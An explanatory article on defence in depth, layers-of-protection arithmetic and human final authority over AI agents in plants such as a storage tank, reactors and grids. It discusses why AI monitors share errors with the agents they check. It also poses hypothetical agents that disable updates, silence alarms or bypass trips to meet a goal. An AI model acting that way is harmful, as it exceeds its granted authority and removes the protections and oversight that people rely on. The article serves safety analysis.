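# Defence in depth and human authority over AI agents in safety-critical systems

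## What are defence in depth and execution authority?

Defence in depth is a way of protecting people from a dangerous process with successive, independent levels, each of which acts if the one before it fails. Nuclear power stations, chemical works and electricity networks all rely on some version of it. Execution authority is the technical power to make a command take effect, such as opening a valve or disconnecting a power line, rather than only recommending it. In these industries, that power has mostly belonged to trained operators and to simple automatic devices whose behaviour engineers fixed in advance. AI agents are a newer candidate for this authority. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take a series of actions towards a goal, and some agents can now issue commands as well as give advice.

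### Five levels and four barriers

The standard account of defence in depth comes from *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report written by a group of experts who advise the agency's head. Engineers usually cite it by its series number, INSAG-10.

The idea began with physical barriers. In a water-cooled reactor, four of them stand between the radioactive material and the outside world: the solid material of the fuel itself, the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. Barriers alone gave too little assurance, the group explained, because nothing in that scheme protected the barriers themselves. Designers therefore added levels of defence, at first three. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 showed that plants also had to prepare for events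 worse than any in their original design, and the list grew to five:

1. Prevention of abnormal operation and failures. Designers leave wide margins, builders work to a high standard, and operators get good training and enough time to respond.
2. Control of abnormal operation. Automatic controls and regular inspection catch a deviation and bring the plant back to normal before it reaches a safety limit.
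3. Control of the accidents that the designers foresaw, such as a broken cooling pipe. Special safety systems start up and keep the reactor core from damage.
4. Control of severe conditions beyond the original design. Staff use whatever works, including equipment with no safety role. Any source of fresh water will do if the normal cooling is gone.
5. Emergency response outside the plant, such as sheltering, evacuation and control of foodstuffs.

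Prevention comes first, because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves the conditions its operators know well. The overall aim is that an equipment or human failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several levels, should not spread and endanger the levels after it. The group called the independence of the levels a key element in meeting this aim. If the controls at the second level and the safety systems at the third share a power supply, losing that supply disables both levels.

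The group acknowledged that independence has limits. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Independent later levels may not be feasible for the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, so designers take extra care with materials, inspection and safety margins instead.

Under INSAG-10, having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one of them missing, and operators may not use their plans for severe accidents to excuse weak design at earlier levels. Both rules count against connecting a less predictable AI controller on the grounds that later levels will catch its mistakes.

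The IAEA still uses this scheme. Its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) checks plants against the same five levels, and its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends INSAG-10 to small modular reactors.

### A storage tank

A storage tank is far simpler than a reactor, but it can illustrate most of the argument about agents. The tank in this example has a floor area of 50 square metres and holds a liquid that must not escape. A pump fills it through an inlet valve. A level controller reads a sensor and adjusts the valve to keep the liquid at the height the operators have chosen.

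If the liquid nevertheless rises to 8 metres, an alarm sounds in the control room and the operator should stop the filling. At 9 metres an automatic trip shuts off the inflow, using its own sensor and shut-off valve. At 10 metres the tank overflows, and a containment wall around it catches the spill. The one-metre gaps give the operator time to act before the trip and the valve time to close before the tank overflows.

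The trip is a protection system, a simple automatic system, separate from normal control, that brings the process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. Process engineers would call it a layer of protection, meaning one device, procedure or barrier that can by itself stop an accident from developing.

The tank roughly fits INSAG-10's five levels. Sound construction and the level controller belong to the first level, the alarm and the operator's response to the second, the trip to the third, the wall to the fourth, and the local fire service to the fifth. The fit is loose because the levels overlap even in INSAG-10, which lists protection systems under both the second and the third.

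### Automation and autonomy

The trip closes its valve without human approval. Safety engineering has long accepted machines that act this way, so an objection to AI agents has to rest on something other than the lack of approval.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States distinguish automation from autonomy in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). An automated system carries out a specific task by following rules that people wrote beforehand. Their example is a reactor protection system, which acts when a measurement such as temperature or pressure passes a defined limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for or anticipated before it went into service. The regulators treat AI as distinct from both, because many AI tools only support a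 human decision and a system might be autonomous without using AI.

The American regulator, the NRC, had earlier defined autonomy slightly differently. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, counts a system as autonomous when training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. A small trained model that only adjusts the tank's inlet valve is autonomous under this definition, but arguably not under the later one if it only ever meets conditions its designers expected. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will usually count as autonomous under both definitions.

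The distinction matters because an engineer can list and test everything the trip will do, but nobody can do that for a system meant to handle the unforeseen. The three regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of their control circuits and readily notice when a circuit misbehaves.

Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, since they help only with events that somebody thought of. INSAG-10 therefore divided the work between automatic systems and people. Automatic systems handle the first phase of an incident, when human error is most likely to do harm. People, given enough time and information, handle situations that no one could fully plan for. An autonomous agent fits neither role, because it would handle unplanned situations at machine speed.

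### From language model to agent

A language model becomes an agent mostly through the equipment around it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, data sources, a memory and a way of planning. The owner gives the agent a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and sets the conditions that trigger it to work. The owner also gives it permissions to operate other systems, which the agencies call "action and execution privileges". These privileges mean that the text the model produces can act as a command to another system, whereas a chatbot without them only produces text for a person to use.

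An agent's privileges matter because a goal doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. If the agent could only recommend this, an administrator could ignore the bad suggestion.

Execution authority is thus something the owner grants, and it has little to do with how capable the model is. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) observe in *AI-GRACE*, a method for planning the use of agents in organisations, that the same language model can serve as a read-only assistant or as an agent with permission to change operational records. The tank's trip has full power over a valve despite having virtually no intelligence. Even the most advanced model would have no execution authority if it only read the tank's log and wrote a weekly summary.

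Execution authority ranges from bounded to unconstrained. In bounded execution, the agent can take only listed actions, within set ranges and under set conditions, and it cannot change any of these limits. An agent has unconstrained execution authority when no independent check, limit or human decision comes between its choice and the effect.

### Where commands travel

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office. Besides factory systems, it includes building management, fire control and the systems that lock and unlock doors.

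Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. These levels are unrelated to INSAG-10's five levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) to map where AI appears or might appear.

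| Purdue level | What sits there | On the tank | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and the devices that move things | Level sensor, pump, inlet valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Level controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
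| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operators' screens for one process | Control-room display, 8-metre alarm | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including archives of past readings | Record of levels and flows | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Orders and delivery schedules | Agents and language models for business processes, combined analysis of plant and office data |

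The 9-metre trip does not fit neatly into any one row because it has its own sensor, logic and valve and should depend on as little of the rest of the system as possible.

Readings mostly travel up through these levels, and commands travel down. CISA and its partners place predictive models in levels 0 to 3 and language models typically in levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. What an agent can control depends more on its connections than on its level. An agent on the business network that receives only exported readings cannot move the tank's inlet valve, but it can if someone opens a path from that network down to the tank's level controller.

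The agencies also distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a plant's normal procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which influences control directly. They warn that with active AI, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

### A scale of authority

Software can hold more or less authority over a plant, and five steps cover the range:

1. Read only. The agent sees the tank's level and can look up its history.
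2. Advise. It recommends that the operator close the inlet valve.
3. Act after approval. It prepares the command, which waits until the operator accepts it.
4. Act within limits. It moves the valve by itself, inside a range that it cannot alter.
5. Act without limits. It can send any command that the equipment will accept, and nothing independent stands in the way.

The third step puts a human in the loop, so an action waits for a person's approval. The fourth usually puts a human on the loop, so the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for using AI in software security, makes the same distinction. On its scale, a person in the loop approves each action separately, whereas a person on the loop sets limits beforehand, can veto or halt the work in real time, and checks a sample of it afterwards. With a person on the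 loop, the system may take only reversible actions with limited consequences.

However, a person on the loop is no substitute for the limits. If a command takes effect before the supervisor can react, the agent's choice leads to the result without any human decision. Unless there is some other check, the agent is then on the fifth step, even with a supervisor watching.

Several researchers have published scales of this kind, most of which have no fifth step. The scale in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, ends at a "bounded closed loop", in which the system may carry out reversible actions that people approved in advance and must have a kill switch. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at the top of the scale may pass only bounded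 authority on to other agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise keeps its most independent agents within authorised policies and boundaries.

The exceptions are partial. The NRC's scale ends with a fully autonomous system that does not rely on human intervention or oversight, but the regulator included that level to decide how much scrutiny each kind of system needs. The top level in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also removes the human, but it applies only to systems that meet all of a set of criteria. Technical limits can also stay in place when the human is removed.

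Systems in use or under test mostly have lower levels of authority. Of the 22 systems built on language models that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within restricted limits. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of language models in the management of computing networks, and the highest authority in those studies was also bounded. Both surveys concern computing services, where an operator can often undo a mistake, so they are weak evidence about systems that control pumps and breakers.

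Wu and colleagues also argue that authority belongs to particular actions more than to an agent as a whole, and that it divides into separate rights to select an action, authorise it, execute it and recover afterwards. One system in their review responds to minor security threats by itself and passes serious ones to human experts. The same approach applies to physical plants, where an agent at the tank might adjust the inlet valve freely, need approval to start a second pump, and only be able to read the trip's status.

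Few designers, then, set out to build the fifth step, but an organisation can still reach it through neglect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses then gains all of the agent's permissions. The agencies advise never granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

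The dispute over AI agents in safety-critical plants is about this last step and, more practically, about where the step before it should end. Suppose an agent may move the tank's inlet valve whenever the level is below 8 metres. Someone still has to decide whether it may raise the alarm setting, silence an alarm it judges to be false, or bypass the trip for an hour so a technician can test the sensor. Each of these is a single command, like moving the valve, but bypassing the trip removes a level of defence instead of only adjusting the process.

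## When do layers of protection fail together, and what does an agent change?

Engineers can estimate how much protection a plant loses when someone bypasses a trip. Many process plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for estimating how often an accident will get past every layer. It came into general use after a textbook appeared in 2001, according to a paper co-written by two of the method's originators (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*).

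### Multiplying the layers

The analyst picks an initiating event, such as a controller failure, and estimates how many times a year it happens. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Multiplying these numbers gives the frequency of the accident:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃ …

If the result is above the plant's target, the engineers add a layer or improve an existing one.

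Suppose the storage tank's level controller fails and leaves the inlet valve open once every ten years. The operator fails to stop the filling one time in 10, the trip fails one time in 100, and the containment wall fails one time in 100. A spill beyond the wall then happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in a million years.

The figures are illustrative, but the one for the controller is close to a limit in IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for protection systems in the process industries. Under an earlier edition (IEC, 2003), plants could not assume that an ordinary control system would have a dangerous failure less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

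The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) includes among the method's rules that the layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. An agent that controls the inlet valve and has access to the alarm or the trip can violate both requirements.

| Situation | Controller fails, per year | Operator's PFD | Trip's PFD | Wall's PFD | Spills per year |
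|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| An agent causes the overfilling and also suppresses or misreads the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| The agent also bypasses the trip | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻³ |

The equipment is the same in all three rows. Spills are a thousand times as frequent in the last row as in the first, and the wall is the only layer of protection left, because no command can move it.

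The table assumes the worst case, in which the agent's mistake always disables the other layers. If the mistake always disables the alarm but bypasses the trip in only a tenth of cases, the trip fails with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and spills happen about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, still roughly 100 times the original figure. The result depends heavily on how often the bypass and the overfilling coincide, which engineers can't look up as they would a valve's failure rate. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 acknowledged that many systematic causes of failure, which are faults in design or procedure rather than random breakdowns, can be judged only qualitatively.

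An agent might control the tank better than the old controller. But if it had a tenth as many control failures and could still defeat the alarm and the trip, spills would happen 10⁻⁴ times a year, which is 100 times as often as with no agent. To break even, it would have to cut control failures a thousandfold, to one in 10,000 years. The plant can get the benefit of better control without giving the agent access to the alarm or the trip, and the same tenfold improvement would then reduce spills to 10⁻⁷ a year.

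### Failures with one cause

Engineers dealt with shared causes of failure long before AI agents. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several layers, or several copies of a device, fail. For example, two shut-off valves might stick because the same technician fitted the wrong seals to both.

The usual way to put a number on this is the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to the engineer Fleming and describes as still the default model in safety standards. Beta (β) is the fraction of a device's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. If two channels each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

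βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. For independent channels it would be 10⁻⁴, so sharing a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both channels fail |
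|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |

*Per-State Signatures* puts β typically between 1% and 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. It uses 5% as a realistic value, 20% for poor separation and 50% as a stress case.

If each channel becomes ten times as reliable but β stays at 10%, the pair becomes only about ten times as reliable, whereas a pair of independent channels would become a hundred times as reliable. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection at the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, likewise concludes that even a small common cause can dominate the failure probability of two good barriers. It recommends channels that measure different physical quantities, use different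 technologies and draw on different power supplies. On the tank, a mechanical float switch could back up an electronic level sensor.

### Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011 is the best-known case of one hazard defeating several levels of defence. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators, switchgear and batteries. Operators lost third-level cooling systems and many of the instruments and power supplies they needed for the improvised measures of the fourth level. Three reactor cores melted. Damage from the earthquake and tsunami also hampered the emergency response outside the plant, which is the fifth level.

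Multiplying the generators' separate failure probabilities would have given a very small probability of all the generators failing, because that calculation doesn't account for a flood disabling them together. INSAG-10, a report by the IAEA's advisers, had warned about flooding 15 years earlier.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, engineers at the French electricity company EDF, argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that Fukushima confirmed the value of defence in depth. The international discussions that followed focused particularly on the independence of the levels and on external events that could breach several of them. For the engineers, the aim is "sufficient" rather than complete independence, because an earthquake loads all of a reactor's physical barriers at once and designers already find the existing requirements difficult to satisfy.

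### How an agent connects separate layers

An agent can become a shared cause inside the plant in at least four ways:

- It has access to several levels. An agent that adjusts the tank's valve, sorts its alarms and schedules its maintenance could misjudge the level once and then act on that mistake in all three jobs.
- It shares sensors or credentials with a protective layer. If the agent and the trip read the same sensor, a stuck reading misleads both. If the agent's account can also log in to the computer that engineers use to program the trip, whoever takes over the account can reach the trip as well.
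- It can change setpoints, the values at which devices act. Raising the alarm from 8 metres to 8.9 would leave room for only 5 cubic metres of liquid before the trip at 9 metres, instead of 50. The operator would have a tenth of the time to respond, even though nothing had broken and the alarm would pass a test at its new setting.
- The same AI model runs both the agent and its monitor. A report or sensor pattern that misleads the agent is then likely to mislead the monitor too.

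Many plants already have some of the connections an agent would need to reach both the control and protection systems. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for plant owners from the 61508 Association, describes how older plants kept the two on separate networks, with separate engineering computers and often different suppliers. Later designs joined them over a common network, then gave them a common engineering computer, and a few ran both in one controller. The association described the joined designs as increasingly prevalent and warned that cyber security risks grow with integration. A shared engineering computer would normally have access controls to prevent accidental changes to the protection system, but these help only if the agent's account lacks permission to make those changes.

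Even a separate protection system usually accepts some messages from the control system. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee for protection-system standards, says on the company's podcast that control systems routinely send two kinds of command, bypasses and resets. A bypass makes the protection system ignore a sensor or leave a valve alone. Designers must ensure that nobody can send one by accident, and an agent with access to the control system is another possible sender.

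People can also make layers fail together. Marszal gives the example of a single switch that bypasses several devices. Someone could throw it by mistake or leave it on for too long. Agents add two complications. Copies of one agent might run 50 tanks and make the same misjudgement at all of them. An agent also works towards a goal, so it may take several harmful actions together because they all serve that goal. If the goal is to finish a delivery on time, keeping the valve open, clearing the alarm and bypassing the trip all help. An analyst who treats these as three unrelated failures will greatly underestimate the chance of all three happening together.

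### What IEC 61511 lets plants share

The process industries have had rules on shared components for decades. The current set of IEC 61511 parts that IEC (2026) sells still includes the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment.

The standard requires control and protection systems to be separate but allows exceptions. Under the 2003 edition, a control system that doesn't meet the standard must be separate enough from the protection system that the protection system can still do its job. The two may exchange information and share devices if the plant can show that a control failure won't compromise protection. According to Marszal, the 2016 edition keeps this qualification.

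The rules are stricter for a shared device whose failure would start an accident. Suppose the tank's controller and trip share one level sensor, which sticks at 5 metres. The controller keeps the valve open because the tank seems half full, and the trip does nothing for the same reason. The 2003 edition allowed such an arrangement only if an analysis confirmed that the overall risk was acceptable. Kenexis reads the standard more strictly, as excluding any single component whose failure both starts the hazardous event and stops the protection system from acting, unless the plant has a rigorous mathematical proof, which it often can't get.

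IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction engineers can credit to a plant's control system. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition lets a protective function in the control system count for at most a tenfold reduction. If a control-system failure starts the event, engineers may count only one protective layer that runs through the same system, but they may count two if something else starts it, such as a pump failure. Marszal calculates that two functions sharing only a central processor can still reduce risk a hundredfold together, but not a thousandfold, which supports the limit. A standby controller doesn't count as independent, because it shares parts and software with the main one.

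An agent that moves the inlet valve is in effect part of the control system, so these limits apply to it. If the agent overfills the tank, the plant can count the operator's alarm as one layer of protection, provided the alarm is separate enough from whatever failed. An AI monitor on the same control system would be a second layer, so the plant could not count it, however well it performed in tests.

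A note in the standard's 2003 edition covers protection systems that also run non-safety software. Programming access to that software must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function, and an agent allowed to edit the software would have to meet this condition. The 2016 edition adds networks, engineering tools, operators' screens and bypass tools to the things engineers can consider when they assess independence. An agent is likely to use several of these.

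### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A monitor outside the control system might still count as a layer if it usually caught the agent's mistakes. Developers of AI safety techniques often hope to stack several imperfect checks in this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times if they were independent. If a tenth of each technique's failures had a cause common to all ten, the beta-factor model would put the chance of all ten failing together at about one in 100, no better than a single technique that failed that often.

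Several recent studies have measured how much AI models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so progress in AI may not solve the problem.

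Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel of models does better. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. By a standard formula, the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in 11.

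Models also tend to make the same errors in law and forecasting. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading companies' models across 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

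Using a different company's model for the monitor is the obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then the chance that both accept the same false claim is

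p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers tested 15 models, partly by reading judgements from the models' internal activity. With one such method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' individual error rates, which varied widely, also mattered.

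Suppose that an agent and its monitor each wrongly accept 10% of unsafe commands. If their errors were independent, the monitor would miss 10% of the agent's mistakes. By the formula, it would miss about 42% if the errors had a correlation of 0.36, and about 33% if the correlation were 0.26. The monitor would then reduce risk by a factor of about two or three instead of ten.

Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't remove the failures they share. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If a shared cause hides 5% of faults from every auditor, at least 5% will escape no matter how many auditors the owner adds. In their headline calculation, they assume rather than measure a common-cause share of 90% for auditors from the agent's model family.

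Some evidence points the other way. On 98% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, although it found some when the models had to write their own answers. Majority voting discards a lone correct answer, but a safety check could instead stop a command whenever any monitor objects. This would cause false stops, which are tolerable if they only delay a delivery but may be dangerous if they cut off a hospital's electricity.

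Shared mistakes also occur outside AI. As Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard, so separate teams get them wrong.

The studies of AI models used questions with known answers, and many of the models were older than today's best. None of the studies measured how often a monitor misses dangerous commands at a working plant. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't provide a β that an engineer could use in a safety calculation.

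### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

An AI monitor is an extra layer, and safety researchers have long disagreed about how much extra layers help. In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of layered defence, which compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese and its weaknesses to the holes. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator pressing the wrong button. Others come from latent conditions, such as a poor design or a missed inspection, which can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

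The Swiss cheese model makes it natural to add another layer of protection, but it doesn't explain why the holes in the layers would line up. An agent with access to several layers can make holes in all of them at once.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more layers always help. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have so many interacting parts, and problems spread through them so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen. Safety devices add parts and therefore new interactions. One of his cases was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where designers had added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece of this plating came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

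In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pointed out that breaching one defence in a well-protected system usually has no visible effect. People under pressure to save money or time therefore get no warning as they wear down the defences, and each may rely on layers that somebody else has already weakened. If someone bypasses the tank's trip for a month, nothing will happen unless the controller and the operator also fail. An agent that adjusts settings to cut costs could weaken the defences in the same way, but much faster.

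The main reply to Rasmussen is that plants can make hidden faults visible. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 calls for provisions for testing, such as an alarm during a bypass. When a test reveals a dangerous fault in a part that a safety function depends on entirely, the plant must either repair it within a set time, with substitute measures that reduce risk by at least as much as the missing function did, or bring the process to a safe state. INSAG-10's rule against running a plant with an element of defence missing has a similar purpose. These measures depend on people finding out about the fault, so they fail if the agent that sets a bypass can also silence the bypass alarm.

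Some of Perrow's critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that good training and overlapping checks can keep very complex operations safe. A more practical reply is to keep the added layers simple. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly. They still recommend defence in depth for systems that contain AI, with simpler systems guarding the AI and conventionally engineered ones at the end of the chain. Perrow's objection applies much less to a float switch than to a second language model, which has its own tools, permissions and unpredictable responses.

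Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that simple guards are not always possible. A float switch can detect that a tank is too full, but the guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which is hard to do without more AI.

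## What does it mean for a human operator to have the final decision?

When a plant relies on safeguards that act without human approval, it is unclear how much of the final decision remains with the operator. Final decision authority is the operator's recognised right and practical ability to approve, refuse, override or stop an action. The right comes from laws, licences and company procedures. The ability depends on time, information and working controls, so an operator can lose it even if the rules don't change.

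### Six powers

In everyday use, "the final decision" bundles together at least six powers. On the storage tank they are:

- Setting goals and limits. Someone chooses the normal level and puts the alarm at 8 metres and the trip at 9.
- Approving. A proposal to start a second pump waits until someone accepts it.
- Refusing. Someone turns the proposal down, and the pump stays off.
- Overriding. Someone takes over from the level controller and sets the valve by hand.
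- Stopping. Someone halts the filling, without having to know what should happen next.
- Answering for the result. If the tank overflows, someone has to explain it to the company, the regulator or a court.

These powers often belong to different people. An engineer may set the alarm and trip levels, a shift supervisor may approve the second pump, and the operator at the screen may override the controller.

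An operator can approve or refuse an action before it takes effect, but overriding or stopping it helps only if the operator notices it in time. Speed therefore matters much more for a human on the loop than for a human in the loop. Approval also means little unless the operator is free to refuse. If refusing an agent's proposals delays deliveries and earns the operator a reprimand, the operator will tend to accept them.

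Stopping a process helps only if it has a safe state to stop in. The tank has one, because closing the inlet valve ends the danger. A reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat immediately after shutdown and needs cooling long afterwards. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all, so its pilots need the authority to override the automation and the skill to fly the aircraft themselves.

*Human Authority*, an unsigned wiki page on AI in nuclear control rooms, describes several controls for operators. One holds a safety-significant action until the operator confirms it, another halts the output of every AI agent at once, and a third mutes a single agent. The page assumes that the agents only advise. If an agent could also issue commands, a mute button that hid its messages but didn't stop its commands would make matters worse.

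Answering for the result is the hardest power to hand over, because software can't lose a licence or go to prison. If an agent takes over the other five powers, a person may still have to answer for actions they couldn't refuse or stop. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### Reactor operators, pilots and grid operators

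Existing rules divide these powers in some detail. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches the conditions in *Conditions of licenses* (10 CFR 50.54) to every power reactor's operating licence.

Under paragraph (i), a plant may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with a few exceptions such as trainees. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which governs whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that may affect power or reactivity, such as a valve that changes the temperature of the water returning to the reactor. People without a licence may operate this equipment, but only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.

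Paragraphs (x) and (y) cover emergencies. A plant may depart from its licence if public health and safety immediately require it and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. At least a senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that someone with greater authority may also approve it. The regulator's newer rules for advanced reactors, as reproduced in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), contain a nearly identical provision.

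These paragraphs were written with people in mind. The accompanying licensing rules in the eCFR apply to "any individual who manipulates the controls", and an AI agent is not an individual. Yet the rules have never kept machines from acting, since many reactors have automatic systems that move the control rods as part of a design the regulator has reviewed. Engineers have commonly read the same paragraphs as prohibiting a grid dispatcher's computer from directly raising and lowering a reactor's power.

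Paragraph (j) would be harder to apply to an agent that adjusted other equipment, because an operator might not be able to consent in the morning to everything the agent could do that day. The rule requires knowledge as well as consent, and an operator who can't tell which valve the agent will move next has little knowledge of what it will do. Consent in advance therefore seems insufficient, at least for an agent with a free choice of actions, although consent to a short list of defined actions might be enough.

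Section 50.54 was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to the eCFR, but its staffing provisions may become looser. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff.

Aviation gives more of the powers to one person. Under 14 CFR 91.3, a rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and has "final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with the emergency, and must send the FAA a written report if it requests one. But air traffic controllers still set some of the limits by assigning routes and altitudes. Under 14 CFR 91.123,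 pilots may depart from a clearance without getting a new one only in an emergency or to follow a warning from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the North American electricity grid. It uses the term "system operator" for a person in a control centre who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time. Companies must fill these posts with people who hold a NERC certificate. Under the standard TOP-001, the company that runs a transmission network must keep it reliable, either by acting itself or by instructing others. Power stations and local distributors must follow its instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

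TOP-001 also requires companies to give their system operators the authority to approve planned outages of the operators' monitoring and control equipment. A maintenance department needs their consent to take this equipment out of service, and would still need it if an agent drew up the maintenance schedule. When something goes wrong, NERC penalizes the company, whereas the FAA can act against the individual pilot.

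Each of these regimes gives a qualified operator wide discretion in an emergency, but within limits that someone else set for normal operation.

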